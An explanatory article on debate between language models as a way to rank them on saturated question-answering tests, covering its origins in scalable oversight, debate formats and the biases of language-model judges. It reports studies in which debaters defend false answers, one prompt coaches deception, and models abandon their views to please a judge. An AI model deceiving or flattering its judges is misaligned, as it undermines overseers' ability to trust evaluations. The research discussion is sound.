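# Debate as an evaluation method for question answering, and whether weak judges can rank stronger debaters

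## Why question-answering tests are being turned into debates

Debate-based evaluation compares language models by having two of them argue over a test question while a judge picks the winner. The question comes from an ordinary test with an official answer. One model defends that answer and the other argues for a different one. The judge, usually a third language model, reads the exchange without knowing which answer is official. Researchers then rank the models by their wins across many questions and pairings. They have turned to this method because the usual way of scoring such tests no longer separates the best models.

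Question-answering tests are usually marked on the final answer alone. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote to be hard even for someone with a search engine. One question describes two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. The energies of such short-lived states are slightly uncertain, here by less than a millionth of an electronvolt, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is safely big enough. Vals AI's leaderboard *GPQA Diamond* (2026) prompts the model to reason step by step and finish with "The correct answer is" and a letter. A short program then searches the output for that phrase and gives the model a point if the letter matches the reference answer, the one the dataset records as correct. The reasoning isn't marked, so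 a lucky guess earns the full point. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.

MMLU-Pro replaced an older test, MMLU, that had become too easy. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MMLU-Pro as having 12,032 questions in 14 domains, with ten options each. Blind guessing therefore yields about 10%, compared with 25% on GPQA, which has four options per question.

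### Saturation and contamination

GPQA is hard for people, but leading models now score above 90% on Diamond, its 198-question subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test runs, lists scores of 65% for experts with doctorates, 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, and 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the Vals AI table of 1 September 2026, the top model scores 95.45% and the tenth scores 93.18%, a difference of about four and a half questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

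This is saturation, where leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If the ratio is R, their index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. The Vals AI scores for first and fifth place, 95.45% and 93.94%, give an index of about 0.97, well inside the band that Akhtar and colleagues label very high. To stop very large tests from dominating the comparison, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. With all 198 questions counted, the index drops to about 0.64, though the gap is still smaller than its standard error.

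Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Larger benchmarks held up better, and older ones tended to do worse. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but the evidence is thin because only eight of the 60 benchmarks did so.

MMLU-Pro is nearly saturated too. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* is 89.8%, the next two are 89.5%, and all three belong to models from late 2025. Developers have also been dropping these older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score, but warns that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may drop a test because of cost or positioning. Anthropic's system card (the document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and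 Mythos 5 still had a section on GPQA Diamond, but the card for their 5.1 successors does not.

Small gaps near the ceiling can also come from things other than knowledge. Claude Fable 5's score of 93.18% at Vals AI includes questions that it refused and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score falls to 55.56% if refusals count as failures.

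Contamination, a separate fault, means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data, so a right answer may be a remembered one. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) deliberately gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, further training on the questions it would face, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. A model that can search the web can also find answers during the test. When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, it blocks a long list of web addresses, including dataset hosts, homework-sharing sites and individual papers.

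A contaminated score is too high for what the model can do. A test can also saturate without any leak, and its scores may then be accurate but useless for ranking models.

One remedy is to write harder questions, but this takes many experts. Cao and Zhao point out that Humanity's Last Exam needed nearly 1,000 of them, from more than 500 institutions. Another remedy is to get more information from existing questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried this without debate. It collected transcripts in which models had solved easy items correctly, had a judge model compare them in pairs, and used the comparisons to predict each model's performance on harder, held-out items. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the saturated scores alone. So a judge can detect some of the difference in ability between two models even when both answer correctly.

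The same experiments suggest that a judge that compares models well within one generation may misjudge the next. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and science, the pairwise method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

### The original proposal

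Debate between AI systems began as an idea for training them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worried that some tasks would be too complicated for people to recognise good behaviour, and so to train a system by approving it. They proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent said the most useful true things. Both agents train by playing against copies of themselves.

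Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and might have chosen wrongly after any of the earlier statements. The debate ends only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

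The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best strategy is to be honest and convincing, and a judge much less capable than the debaters can still reach the right answer. They consider whether the claim holds in a given setting an empirical question, and don't assert that it is true in general.

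The case for debate includes a mathematical analogy. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below about a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice was right from the start, Bob has no winning move. In complexity theory, a judge working alone and limited to quick calculations (polynomial time) can settle the problems in the class P. If a single adviser supplies evidence to check, the judge can settle those in NP. With two opposed advisers who play perfectly, the judge can settle those in PSPACE, which covers every problem solvable in a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes.

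Perfect play is a large assumption. The original theory could require the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that reduce this to a polynomial number. The only experiment in the 2018 paper was modest. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike the revealed pixels, sentences in a text debate can be false.

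### Three uses of the word

"Debate" now refers to several practices that want different things from the exchange.

Scalable oversight studies how a less capable evaluator can supervise a more capable model. In this field, the purpose of debate is to improve the judge's answer, which directly continues the 2018 proposal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a story, quoting passages to a judge who could respond between turns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate instead.

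In multi-agent debate, several models usually propose answers, read each other's and revise their own to reach a final group answer. Cao and Zhao cite work by Du and colleagues and by Li and colleagues in which such exchanges led the models to make up less.

Debate as evaluation measures the debaters. The reference answer is known before the debate begins, so the debate isn't needed to find it. Cao and Zhao give that answer to one model, Pro, and have the other, Con, propose and defend an alternative. They want to learn which model is stronger. Oversight experiments are still relevant because they test how a judge handles better-informed debaters, but they mostly report whether the judge was right, not whether it ranked the debaters correctly.

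### Ranking the debaters and finding the truth

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that favor the reference answer. A model's win rate is the share of debates it wins against an opponent, averaged over both roles, and separation is how far the verdicts move two debaters' win rates from 50%. A judge that always favors the better arguer, whichever answer it defends, would rank the two models correctly but endorse a wrong answer half the time. A judge with enough knowledge of the subject to always pick the reference answer would have perfect accuracy, but the two models would tie because each would win only when defending that answer.

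A little algebra makes this exact. Let two models, A and B, debate every question twice with the roles swapped. Write p for the share of debates that A wins as Pro and q for the share it wins as Con. A's win rate is (p + q)/2. The judge is right when A wins as Pro or loses as Con, so its accuracy is (p + 1 − q)/2. One quantity depends on the sum of p and q and the other on their difference, and neither determines the other:

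| A wins as Pro | A wins as Con | A's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In the last row, perfect accuracy forces a win rate of exactly 50%, so a judge who always recognised the truth could not rank models by their wins. The method needs a judge who is sometimes persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer. Wide gaps between win rates aren't enough either, because a judge who simply preferred the longer speech could produce them even if they had little to do with ability.

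The judge in these tournaments is blind, meaning it is not told which of the two answers is the reference answer. It may also be weak, meaning it answers the questions less accurately on its own than the debaters do. Weak judges matter because when a new model is the most capable one available, every other model that could judge it is weaker, and on many subjects so is every person. If evaluation by debate requires a judge at least as good as the debaters, it won't work on the models that are most important to measure.

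Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to give some reason to hope that weak judges can rank stronger debaters. An amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can estimate which of them is better without being able to evaluate the moves, because the winner is likely to be the stronger player. But the rules of Go determine the winner, so the amateur only has to count the score. A debate over a chemistry question has no such score, and the result is whatever the judge believes it to be. It is therefore unclear whether a weak judge of debates would have the same advantage, and only experiments can settle it.

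Cao and Zhao think that it does carry over. Based on an experiment with seven judges, they write that "even weaker judges can reliably differentiate stronger debaters", and they expect the method to remain meaningful even for superintelligent models. Their claim is about telling debaters apart, so it could be true of judges who often pick the wrong answer. A pair of debaters fully tests the claim only if both answer the questions more accurately than the judge does, because a judge who outscores one of them may simply be spotting that model's mistakes.

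## How a question becomes a debate

Cao and Zhao turn a multiple-choice question into a debate by keeping the question and its reference answer and deleting the wrong options. In an invented example from genetics, two healthy parents are carriers of a recessive disease, which means each has one faulty copy of a gene, but a person needs two to be ill. They have a healthy child. What is the probability that the child is a carrier? The options are 1/4, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the reference answer is 2/3, so the conversion deletes the other three options and keeps the question and 2/3.

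Cao and Zhao delete the answer options so that Con can choose what to defend. A fixed list would force Con to defend plainly wrong answers, which they regard as an alignment concern. They also considered letting both models answer freely, but if both were wrong, the judge's biases would have more influence on the result. Giving Pro the reference answer ensures that one side is right, as long as the dataset's answer is correct.

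### From prompts to a verdict

Cao and Zhao instruct Pro to argue "in favor of the correct answer" and address any counter-arguments. Con sees the same question and answer with the message "The system has rejected the answer as incorrect", which is false unless the dataset is wrong. Con must propose an alternative and argue against the original answer. Both models receive the debate so far before each new speech.

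Cao and Zhao expect these opposed roles to reward reasoning over memory. Having memorised the answer helps neither side much, since Pro is given the answer and Con has to attack it.

Suppose Pro speaks first on the genetics question. It argues that each parent is equally likely to pass on the working or the faulty copy. Of 100 children, about 25 inherit two working copies, 50 are carriers and 25 fall ill. The child in the question is healthy, so it is one of the other 75, and 50 of those are carriers. Con proposes 1/2 instead, arguing that half the children of two carriers are carriers and that staying healthy can't change the genes a child was born with.

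In round two, Pro points out that one half is the share among all 100 children, including the 25 that the question rules out. Con responds with a new argument. It says that some people with two faulty copies never develop symptoms, so a healthy child might have two, and Pro shouldn't have excluded anyone. The claim about symptoms is true of some genetic diseases and sounds expert, but the probability would fall to 1/2 only if the faulty gene never made anyone ill.

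The judge can now choose a side or ask for another round. Pro can answer Con's argument and expose the gap in it only if there is another round.

Debates last between two and five rounds. Cao and Zhao set the minimum to reduce the effect of judge biases, particularly when one of the models has trained on the test. They set the maximum to balance depth against the amount of computation, citing work by Liang and colleagues and by Du and colleagues in which longer debates brought diminishing returns. The models in those studies were debating to improve an answer, so the results don't show how many rounds a judge needs to tell two debaters apart. The upper limit seems to have mattered little in practice, since Cao and Zhao's main tournament of 5,500 debates produced just over 11,000 rounds, about two per debate.

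If the judge still hasn't decided after five rounds, Pro wins for having sustained its defence. Because the models swap roles, this rule favours neither of them, but it pulls their win rates towards 50% and raises the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose the judge leaves 10% of debates undecided, whichever model plays Pro. A model that wins 80% of the rest has an overall win rate of 77%, because the undecided debates split evenly between the two models. A judge who is right in 60% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 64%, because every undecided debate counts as a verdict for the reference answer. Scoring those debates as draws would give the same win rate without raising accuracy.

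### Other ways to choose the sides

Other researchers keep one of the wrong options and assign it to a debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong option. The researchers had noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. They conceded less often when that answer was tempting, because the stories were ambiguous enough for a model to argue for it.

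With this design, every pair of models argues over the same two answers, so a difference in their results can't arise because one Con happened to find a better alternative than another. But the test no longer measures skill at finding a good alternative, and someone must already have written a good wrong option.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues picked each question's wrong option at random. This method works with any multiple-choice dataset, but it can leave a debater defending an absurd answer.

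The same study introduced open debate, in which one model, the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given to the plain question, and its opponent defends the other. To find out how often a model would persuade the judge to accept its own mistakes, Kenton and colleagues reused debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the model's own answer.

Open debate has a serious drawback for ranking models. A model that knows more answers argues the correct side more often, and that side is usually easier to defend. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the protagonist was right on 84% of the questions that came without a source text. If models of different ability debated this way, the stronger model's wins would partly reflect what its ordinary test score already measures. A model that had memorised the answers would nearly always argue the better side, so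 contamination would still inflate its results.

Models that choose their own side may also choose the one they expect the judge to favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked models to pick a side on moral and other subjective questions after reading a description of the judge. The models often abandoned the view they had given earlier for one that the judge would like. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by asking the protagonist the question by itself, when it has no judge to please, and having it defend the answer it gives.

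In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both debaters choose their own positions. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic then agrees or disagrees with it. The judge marks the solution right or wrong, so both debaters can win or both can lose. In an earlier related post, Elasky and Nakasako explain that they don't want to train models to deliberately argue for wrong positions.

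A critic that can agree doesn't need to invent objections. But when it agrees, the two models win or lose together, so the debate doesn't show which is better. Strong models will often agree. In Elasky and Nakasako's earlier experiments on programming tasks, where two debaters each wrote a solution, both GPT-5-mini debaters were correct in 82% of rounds. The proposer-critic format therefore becomes less useful for ranking models as the underlying test saturates, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. The format also requires tasks where a program can check a newly written solution, while Cao and Zhao's method requires only a reference answer.

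Some debates use questions that have no right answer. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, used 25 open topics, such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. Such topics take little work to write, have no answer to leak, and don't require either side to defend an obvious falsehood. However, judge accuracy is undefined without a right answer, so nobody can check whether the judge rewards knowledge or fluency. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge may prefer a model that seems more factual to one that is more factual. They reply that people look for persuasiveness in a chatbot anyway. This defence is reasonable for a test of conversation but poor for a test of subject knowledge, such as chemistry.

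Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024) describes FlagEval-Debate, a contest run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Debate experts review the speeches and an audience votes. The organisers let developers tune their models for the contest, which Baidu and ByteDance did, and configured the OpenAI and Anthropic models themselves. Tuning may help each model perform at its best, but the ranking then partly reflects how well someone prepared each model.

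### Turn order and length

Debates can be sequential or simultaneous. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying and so has the last word. In a simultaneous debate, both models write each speech after reading only the earlier rounds.

| Format | Source of the two positions | Turns | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Zhao | The dataset supplies Pro's, and Con invents its own | The prompts don't fix an order | 2 to 5 |
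| Khan and colleagues | The dataset supplies both | Simultaneous | 3 |
| Kenton and colleagues, open debate | The protagonist takes its own answer, and the opponent gets the other | Simultaneous by default | 3 |
| Elasky and colleagues | The proposer writes a solution, and the critic agrees or disagrees | Simultaneous | 2, after the solution |
| Moniri and colleagues | The topic has two sides | Sequential | 4 |

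The genetics debate was sequential, and Con used the last speech to introduce an argument that Pro couldn't answer. Simultaneous turns wouldn't have stopped Con from saving a new argument for the final round, but Pro would have had the same opportunity. Simultaneous turns also let researchers show the judge the same debate twice with the order of the speeches reversed, as Khan and colleagues did to offset a judge's preference for the first or second position. Reversing a sequential debate would put replies before the arguments they answer. However, debaters who speak simultaneously can't reply to each other until the next round, so a one-round debate has no rebuttal.

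In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of six sequential match-ups, by far more than chance would explain. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous turns, but they compared judge accuracy, and the correct answer was equally likely to come first or second. A judge who favours the second speaker will be right more often when that speaker has the correct answer and wrong more often when the first speaker has it, so the effects on overall accuracy can cancel out. The bias can still distort win rates unless each model speaks second equally often. It is therefore safer to assume that speaking last is an advantage.

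More rounds of debate don't necessarily make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from three rounds over one, and Khan and colleagues' language-model judges were most accurate after one or two. Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds, so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. These results concern the judge's accuracy, and extra rounds might still help to show which of two similar debaters is stronger.

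Length matters because a model may win by writing more. Khan and colleagues found that a language-model judge favoured longer arguments, so they limited the length of speeches. Asking for a set length wasn't enough, since Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot the target by 70 words. They therefore asked for 100 words and discarded any speech shorter than 70 or longer than 150. The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues allowed about 200 words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reduced this to 100 to keep the attention of human judges.

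A strict word limit works less well in technical subjects. Pro's case on the genetics question fits easily into 100 words, but a derivation in quantum mechanics may not, and a model that has to skip steps will look less rigorous than it is. Cao and Zhao's published prompts contain no word limit, so some of the differences between models in their tournament could come from argument length.

### Faulty questions and answers

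This way of turning a question into a debate depends on the reference answer being right. If the dataset had recorded 1/2 for the genetics question, Pro would have to defend a wrong answer, and Con would correctly be told that it was wrong. Swapping roles gives both models a turn on the easier side, so the error need not favour either. It still distorts the measured accuracy of the judge, because a judge who picks the true answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a judge who always picks the true answer will score only 95%.

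Errors of this kind can be common. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 (15%) of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, and ambiguous specifications in 208 (18%). Those rates may not carry over to multiple-choice questions, where the reference is an answer rather than test code. Debate can help find these errors. Elasky and Nakasako noticed that when two models argued over a solution, their disagreement often came from a problem in the task, so they produced a cleaned version of the dataset.

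Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This is a good filter for reading comprehension, but on a test like GPQA it would remove many of the questions that make the test hard, since even specialists get a good share of them wrong.

Con's alternative can be faulty too. It might answer the genetics question with "about 67%", which restates the reference answer of 2/3. Both models would then be defending the same answer, although Con's instructions would still require it to attack 2/3. Cao and Zhao's procedure has no step that checks whether the alternative differs from the reference answer or is actually wrong.

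Deleting the options makes this more likely, because many multiple-choice questions have a single right answer only among the options listed. In the GPQA question about two short-lived quantum states, the reference answer, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is the largest option, but any larger energy difference would also be correct. Without the list, Con can propose 10⁻³ electronvolts and be right. The same may happen with any question that begins "Which of the following". Khan et al. and Kenton et al. avoid the problem by keeping a single wrong option.

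When Con's alternative answer is also correct, it harms the ranking of debaters less than it harms judge accuracy. The better debater may still argue better and win, but a verdict for Con counts as an error even though the judge endorsed a correct answer. A simple improvement would be to have a separate model or a person compare the two answers before the debate and ask Con for another one if both could be true.

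Some questions are of little use for comparing debaters, even when their answers are sound. For example, a normal human body cell has 46 chromosomes, and no other number is plausible. If the question is how many there are, Pro will win whichever model plays it, so the models tie. They also tie if a falsehood is so convincing that Con always wins. A question is useful when the outcome depends on which model is arguing each side. The genetics question may be useful, because 1/2 is a natural mistake but a capable opponent can explain what is wrong with it.

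Letting Con invent its alternative may increase the number of useful questions, since a good debater can look for the most tempting mistake, but it can't help when there isn't one. The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest how much the question alone can determine the verdict. In simultaneous debates, each question received 24 verdicts, with different pairs of models arguing both sides, and on average 84.5% of those verdicts went to the same side. The questions were subjective and the judge may have had firm opinions on them, so the share could well be different for science questions.

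### Arguing for what a model doesn't believe

Developers train chat models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this training hampers a model that has to defend a falsehood. The FlagEval-Debate team saw models agree with their opponents when they shouldn't have, and one model wrote speeches for both sides. The team changed the prompts and the input format to correct this, but each model still made errors of its own.

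In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues worried that two truthful models would drift towards the same position and word it differently, so they required each debater to keep a consistent general view of the topic. A debater assigned the false claim that American policy in the 1970s encouraged exploratory research into supersonic aviation had to argue as though supersonic aircraft had never existed. The rule keeps the debaters' positions distinct, but it can force the debater with the false claim to defend a more extreme one.

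The most direct evidence that a debater's beliefs affect its persuasiveness comes from the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues. They put 300 subjective questions to four models, five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. Each pair of models then debated both sides of those questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held.

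When GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, however, it tended to prefer the ones that went against the model's own view. It found them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence. So visibly worse arguments don't explain why models lost when they argued against their own views. The judge may instead have shared those views. Language models learn from similar text and may hold similar opinions on moral questions, in which case a sincere debater would usually be on the side the judge already favoured. The verdicts also strongly tended to favour one side, which fits this explanation. The experiment shows that models win more often when they argue for views they hold, but it doesn't establish whether insincerity makes them lose.

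If there is a real handicap, it won't affect all models equally. A strong model playing Con can often work out that the reference answer is right, even if the prompt says it was rejected, and then has to argue against its own conclusion. A weaker model may actually believe the alternative it proposes. The same effect could help explain why the Llama model that Cao and Zhao deliberately contaminated did worse as Con after learning the answers. Win rates would then understate the gap between strong and weak models, and a model that readily concedes a false position would rank below an equally capable one that will defend anything.

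## What the judge sees and how it decides

At the end of the second round of the genetics debate, Pro has defended 2/3, Con has defended 1/2, and Pro has not answered Con's last argument, about people who have two faulty copies but no symptoms. Cao and Zhao give the judge the question and the transcript but not the reference answer, and their prompt contains no model names. The judge must reply with one word: "positive" if Pro made the stronger case, "negative" if Con did, or "continue" for another round.

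The human judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues divided their confidence between the two answers in steps of five percentage points, which distinguishes a narrow win from a decisive one in a way that a one-word verdict can't. They also explained their decisions in writing. Confidence is less informative when it comes from a language model. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge and sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In a quarter of these reversals, it was still more than 98% confident.

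### The stronger case or the correct answer

Cao and Zhao ask the judge "which side has made the stronger case" and add that it doesn't need to work out the correct answer. Khan and colleagues, and later Kenton and colleagues, ask the judge to decide which debater is correct.

These instructions can produce different verdicts on the same transcript because they treat the judge's existing knowledge differently. Suppose the judge of the genetics debate was already 90% sure that the answer was 2/3 (odds of 9 to 1), and finds that the speeches alone favour Con by 3 to 1. If told to pick the correct answer, the judge should combine the two using Bayes' rule, which gives odds of 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, in favour of 2/3, so Pro wins. A judge told to pick the stronger case should ignore its earlier opinion and vote for Con.

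Asking the judge which side made the stronger case makes more sense for ranking debaters. The judge's earlier opinion of 2/3 is the same whichever model defends it, so it reveals nothing about the models, and if it is strong enough, Pro will always win. For finding the right answer, however, the judge should use what it already knows. Accuracy measured with one instruction is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy with the other.

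It is unclear how well a language model can set its knowledge aside, since assessing an argument partly means checking whether it is true. For example, a judge needs some knowledge of genetics to see the gap in Con's point about symptoms. None of these three studies tried both instructions on the same transcripts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Other changes of wording have had large effects. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on debates between people on debate.org, where the audience had voted on which side was more convincing. GPT-3.5 matched the audience's choice 82% of the time when asked for the winner, but only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when asked for the loser. GPT-4 fell only from 84% to 81%. Khan and colleagues had a similar problem with quotations. Their system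 marked which quotes appeared in the story, but with the first prompts the judge gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones. It gave them less weight only after the researchers made the instructions more explicit.

### How blind the judge is

A blind judge may already know the reference answer. GPT-4o, the judge in Cao and Zhao's main tournament, answered 72% of the same questions correctly when it took the test itself. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about stories they withheld from the judge. Their language-model judges were right 48% of the time without the story or a debate, which is about chance.

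The transcript can also reveal the official side, because Cao and Zhao give the debaters different prompts. They tell Pro that its answer is correct. Con sees the same answer under the heading "Claimed correct answer" and has to argue against "the original answer". If Con repeats either phrase in a speech, the judge can infer that 2/3 came from the dataset. Pro may also sound more certain because it was told it is right.

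The labels also hint at which side is official, because that side is "positive" in every debate. The judge isn't told this, but the word suggests approval. Con has to respond to an existing answer, so Pro is the natural first speaker. If Pro always opens, the speaking order also reveals the official side.

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt except for the answer to defend, partly to avoid revealing which answer was wrong. They had tried separate prompts, including one that advised the debater defending the wrong answer on how to deceive. The judge became more accurate with separate prompts, but usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong, so accuracy alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

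Identical prompts are harder to write when Con has to invent its answer. One could get the alternative answer first, then give both models the same instructions and give the answers neutral names in random order. An easier check would be to swap the labels in finished transcripts and see whether the verdicts still follow the arguments. Cao and Zhao don't report such a test.

### Biases towards a side

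A leak or bias that favours one side does less harm to a ranking than one that favours a model. Suppose A beats B in 70% of debates as Pro and 50% as Con, and a bias then shifts the results by ten percentage points:

| Bias | A wins as Pro | A wins as Con | A's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Towards Pro | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Towards A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

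When the models swap roles, a bias towards Pro helps model A in one role and hurts it equally in the other, so A's win rate stays the same. The judge still looks more accurate than it is. The bias no longer cancels out if it is so strong that Pro always wins, because the models then tie. A bias towards A helps it in both roles, so swapping roles doesn't remove that bias.

Liu and colleagues measured several side biases in older models. They used 1,500 debates in their natural mix and a balanced set of 1,300 in which each side opened and won equally often. The judge read the debate, then an instruction that named a label for each side.

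The order of the labels in that instruction affected the verdict. When the label for the side against the motion always came second, GPT-3.5 picked that side as the winner in 1,000 of 1,494 debates. When GPT-3.5 judged the same debates with the labels in random order, it picked that side in 769 of 1,496.

The choice of labels mattered even more. When the researchers labelled the side in favour "1" and the side against "-1", GPT-3.5 picked the side against 1,155 times. When they swapped the labels, it picked that side 553 times. GPT-3.5 also picked "B" more often than "A", but showed little bias between "M" and "N", which people don't normally use to number things. GPT-4 had strong label biases too.

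Both models favoured whoever spoke last. In the balanced set, GPT-3.5 picked the side in favour of the motion in 61% of debates when that side spoke last and 33% when it didn't. For GPT-4, the figures were 55% and 45%. The human audience may have had the same bias, since it chose the last speaker in about 68% of debates. A judge can therefore agree with people partly because it shares their biases.

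Liu and colleagues warned that later models might not have these biases, so it is better to test for each one than to assume the figures still hold. However, Carro and colleagues found the last-speaker effect again in their 2025 experiments.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each transcript twice with the sides swapped, as Khan and colleagues did. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order once was enough, since judging both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy and left the judges' average preference for the first or second answer unchanged. With either method, the bias averages out over many debates but can still determine the result of any one of them. A judge who always picks the second answer will give each debater one win when the order is swapped, even if one of them argued much better.

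Neutral labels such as "M" and "N" are an easy improvement on "positive" and "negative", but they don't remove the advantage of speaking last, and the speaking order of a sequential debate can't simply be reversed. Some biases have no obvious source. After Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order and randomised the labels and their positions, GPT-3.5 still favoured the side supporting the motion and GPT-4 favoured the side opposing it.

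### Biases towards a model

Swapping roles can't correct a judge's preference for long speeches, because a wordy model is wordy in both roles. Khan and colleagues measured this preference by having GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debate 291 questions with target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words, and found that ratings rose with length. They had already encountered the problem when testing a technique in which a debater revises its speech after criticism. The revised speeches won more often, but they were also much longer, so it was unclear whether they were any better.

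Word limits reduce this bias but don't remove it. Khan and colleagues chose limits that still allowed one speech to be twice as long as another. Word limits also don't control other features of style, such as a confident tone.

Swapping roles doesn't remove self-preference either, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. This is a concern in Cao and Zhao's tournaments because GPT-4o both judged and competed in the main one, and Llama 4 Scout both judged and won a smaller one on GPQA questions. Llama 4 Scout may have been the best debater there, but its own verdicts aren't enough to establish that.

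The direct evidence of self-preference in debates is weak. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that judges may favour models from their own family. Khan and colleagues had three judges assess the same tournament of 20 debaters and saw no clear sign of this. The Claude 2.1 debater that GPT-4-Turbo ranked highest, in fourth place, came only seventh when Claude 2.1 was the judge. This comparison is confounded, however, because GPT-4-Turbo had also helped select the debaters' speeches.

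Some of the seven judges in Cao and Zhao's experiment also debated, which allows another rough check for self-preference. Each debater took part in 300 debates under each judge. Mistral Large won 209 when it was the judge, 202 under Mixtral 8×7B, 215 under GPT-4o and 233 under GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini won 192 when it was the judge and between 176 and 191 under the other three. These figures rule out a very large self-preference but not a small one, since chance typically moves such totals by about eight wins.

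The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the tournament. If that isn't possible, organisers can discard a judge's verdicts on debates it took part in, though it may still favour closely related models. A panel of judges from several developers reduces the effect of each judge's self-preference, but not of any bias they share.

### Agreement with people

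To test language models as judges, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 opening speeches on 76 topics with human ratings of the same speeches. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5. These were single speeches, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge follows an exchange of arguments.

Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) judged poorly, but above that size, larger models weren't always better judges. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed with people better than GPT-4o did on one measure, weighted kappa, which is based on how closely two raters' scores match beyond what chance would produce.

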